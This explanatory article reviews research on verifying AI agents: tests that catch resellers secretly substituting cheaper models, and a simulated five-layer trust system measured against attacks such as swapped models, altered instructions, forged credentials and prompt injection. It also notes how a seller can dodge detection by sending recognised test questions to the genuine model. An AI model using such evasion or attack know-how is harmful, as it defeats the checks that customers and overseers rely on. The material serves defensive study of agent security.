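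In trials where Fang and colleagues knew whether a model had been substituted, the method detected all 155 substitutions of a model that was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 cases without substitution. On six reseller platforms, 7 of 28 models failed, six of them sold as Claude. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, but chance would explain at most one or two failures in 28. Seven platforms sold the same Claude models at both a low price and a higher one. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on five of them at the low price and on one at the higher price. This pattern fits substitution to save money, though Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would take independent evidence.

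A careful cheat would substitute another model for only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. The tester has to run a copy of that model, so the method works only for models with public weights. With 200 requests, it detected a seller who substituted one answer in ten at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Among 26 services presumed honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The method did much worse in one set-up with ordinary user settings, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, from the developer's own platform. It never detected the substitution at one answer in ten, and detected it only 7% of the time at one in four.

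These tests cost well under a dollar each and don't need the seller's cooperation. But a seller who recognises the test questions can send just those to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues make this harder by generating new questions that look like ordinary ones, though they don't claim to prevent it. The tests also reveal little about the instructions and tools of an agent built on the model, which attestation can cover.

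### Five layers in a simulated federation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026), from California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, combines attestation with most of the other measures proposed for agents. The system has five layers, all in ordinary code outside the model. Nguyen and Husain tested it in a simulation of eight organisations, each with five agents that handled student records, but the attack runs used only two of the organisations.

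The researchers ran each of 14 kinds of attack 75 times, trying five wordings three times on each of five models. A panel of AI models judged whether each attack had been stopped. The researchers switched on the layers one by one, so the "before" column below includes the protection of any earlier layers.

| Layer | What it checks | Attack | Stopped before | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The sender signed with an agent's key | Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
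| Trust | A recognised organisation issued the certificate | Stolen or forged certificate | 56% | 100% |
| | | Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 93% |
| Attestation | The model, one tool and the instructions match the approved ones | Swapped model | 0% | 100% |
| | | Tampered tool | 81% | 100% |
| | | Altered instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Policy | Each database request obeys fixed rules | Repeat of an old transaction | 15% | 75% |
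| | | Unauthorized order to change records | 16% | 71% |
| Accountability | Nothing; it keeps a signed log | | | |

Across all 14 attacks, the share that was stopped rose from 43% to 84%. For prompt injection, it rose only from 51% to 52%, because no layer addresses that attack. It also hardly changed for collusion, in which a request combines private data from two offices. The log flags such requests for review, but blocking them would also block honest work that looks the same.

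The perfect scores are close to guaranteed, because code that refuses every request without a key will refuse the outsider however the request is worded. The more interesting result is that the models, on their own, turned away the outsider seeking a student's grades only 20% of the time. Four of the five models were small ones first released in 2024, so a current model might do better, but the owner would still be relying on its judgement. The swapped model shows a different weakness, because the replacement did its job normally and there was nothing suspicious for any model to notice.

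The attestation results need the most caution. Nguyen and Husain present checking the caller's software as one of the paper's two new features, and the software they released supports it, but the results come from a simulation. In it, the organisation that receives a request checks its own agent, in the same running program, with no signature or protected hardware. The experiment therefore didn't test what the hotel needs, which is a check of a stranger's agent on a stranger's machine. Even the released version relies on a report from that machine, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that it can't detect a false report from a compromised one. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, two of the models tested, the check could only have compared a name or a setting, because outsiders don't have the weights. A reseller that served a different model under the same name would have passed.

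A simulation like this can show that the rules make the intended decisions and don't get in the way of normal work. Agents completed 82 of 90 ordinary tasks without the layers and 83 with them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request, far less than a model takes to answer. The simulation can't show how often such attacks occur, or how well the layers would stop an attacker who had studied them. The smaller differences also mean little, because the figures for attacks that no layer addressed moved by 10 to 25 points between runs, and some of the early runs may have included empty replies from the models. Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the values for three attacks, including altered instructions, from how the checks work rather than measuring them.

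The design also requires organisations to exchange their certificate authorities' public keys before their agents deal with each other, so the hotel would have to arrange this with every travel company that might call.

### Who pays for the proof

Attestation replaces trust in the travel company with trust in whoever made the hardware. For current servers that often means Intel, AMD or a cloud provider such as Amazon, and a government or a competitor may be unwilling to depend on them. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises a signing key, or the factory process that installs it, can forge evidence, and that physical possession of a device allows further attacks. The same chip therefore offers less assurance in a stranger's office than in a well-guarded data centre. A hotel could accept only agents running in such data centres, but it would then reject honest agents running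 on people's own laptops.

The expense is hardest on small developers. Jin and colleagues' system added 34% to response times on average and needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for the smallest one that could run the agent. Running continuously for a month, that is about $140 instead of $8, a difference that would matter to a student offering a free booking agent but not to a travel company. The comparison somewhat overstates the added cost for busy agents, which would outgrow the smallest server anyway.

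Getting onto the approved list may be a bigger obstacle than the server. Someone has to examine each configuration, so a developer who rewrites the agent's instructions twice a week would need a new approval each time. If hotels accepted only attested agents, the lists would tend to fill with the products of a few large companies. Birkholz and colleagues mention reduced access as an alternative to refusal, so a hotel could instead ask agents without evidence for a deposit.

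Developers also have to decide how much to reveal. An agent's instructions are often a trade secret. A hash keeps them private, but the hotel learns nothing from a hash of something it has never seen. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a workaround in which an auditor inspects the private code and publishes a finding tied to its hash. The hotel then relies on the auditor, and the developer has to pay for the audit. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only the guardrail, whose code is public, and keeping the agent secret. But customers have the most reason to worry about the secret part, and a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail to find out what it misses.

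Attestation also takes away some of users' privacy. Evidence from a personal laptop can describe its hardware and software in enough detail to recognise it on every site. If hotels consult a verifier for each booking, the verifier's operator learns which agents the hotels deal with. Some schemes let a machine prove only that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices, which protects the owner's privacy but makes it harder to identify one compromised machine.

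These costs are easiest to justify between organisations that already have a contract. A hospital that hires a company's agent to read patient records can agree on the exact model and instructions, pay for the protected servers and cut off access when a measurement changes. The hotel has much less to gain from attestation when it sells a $180 room. It would do better to take payment in advance, which protects it whatever model the agent runs.
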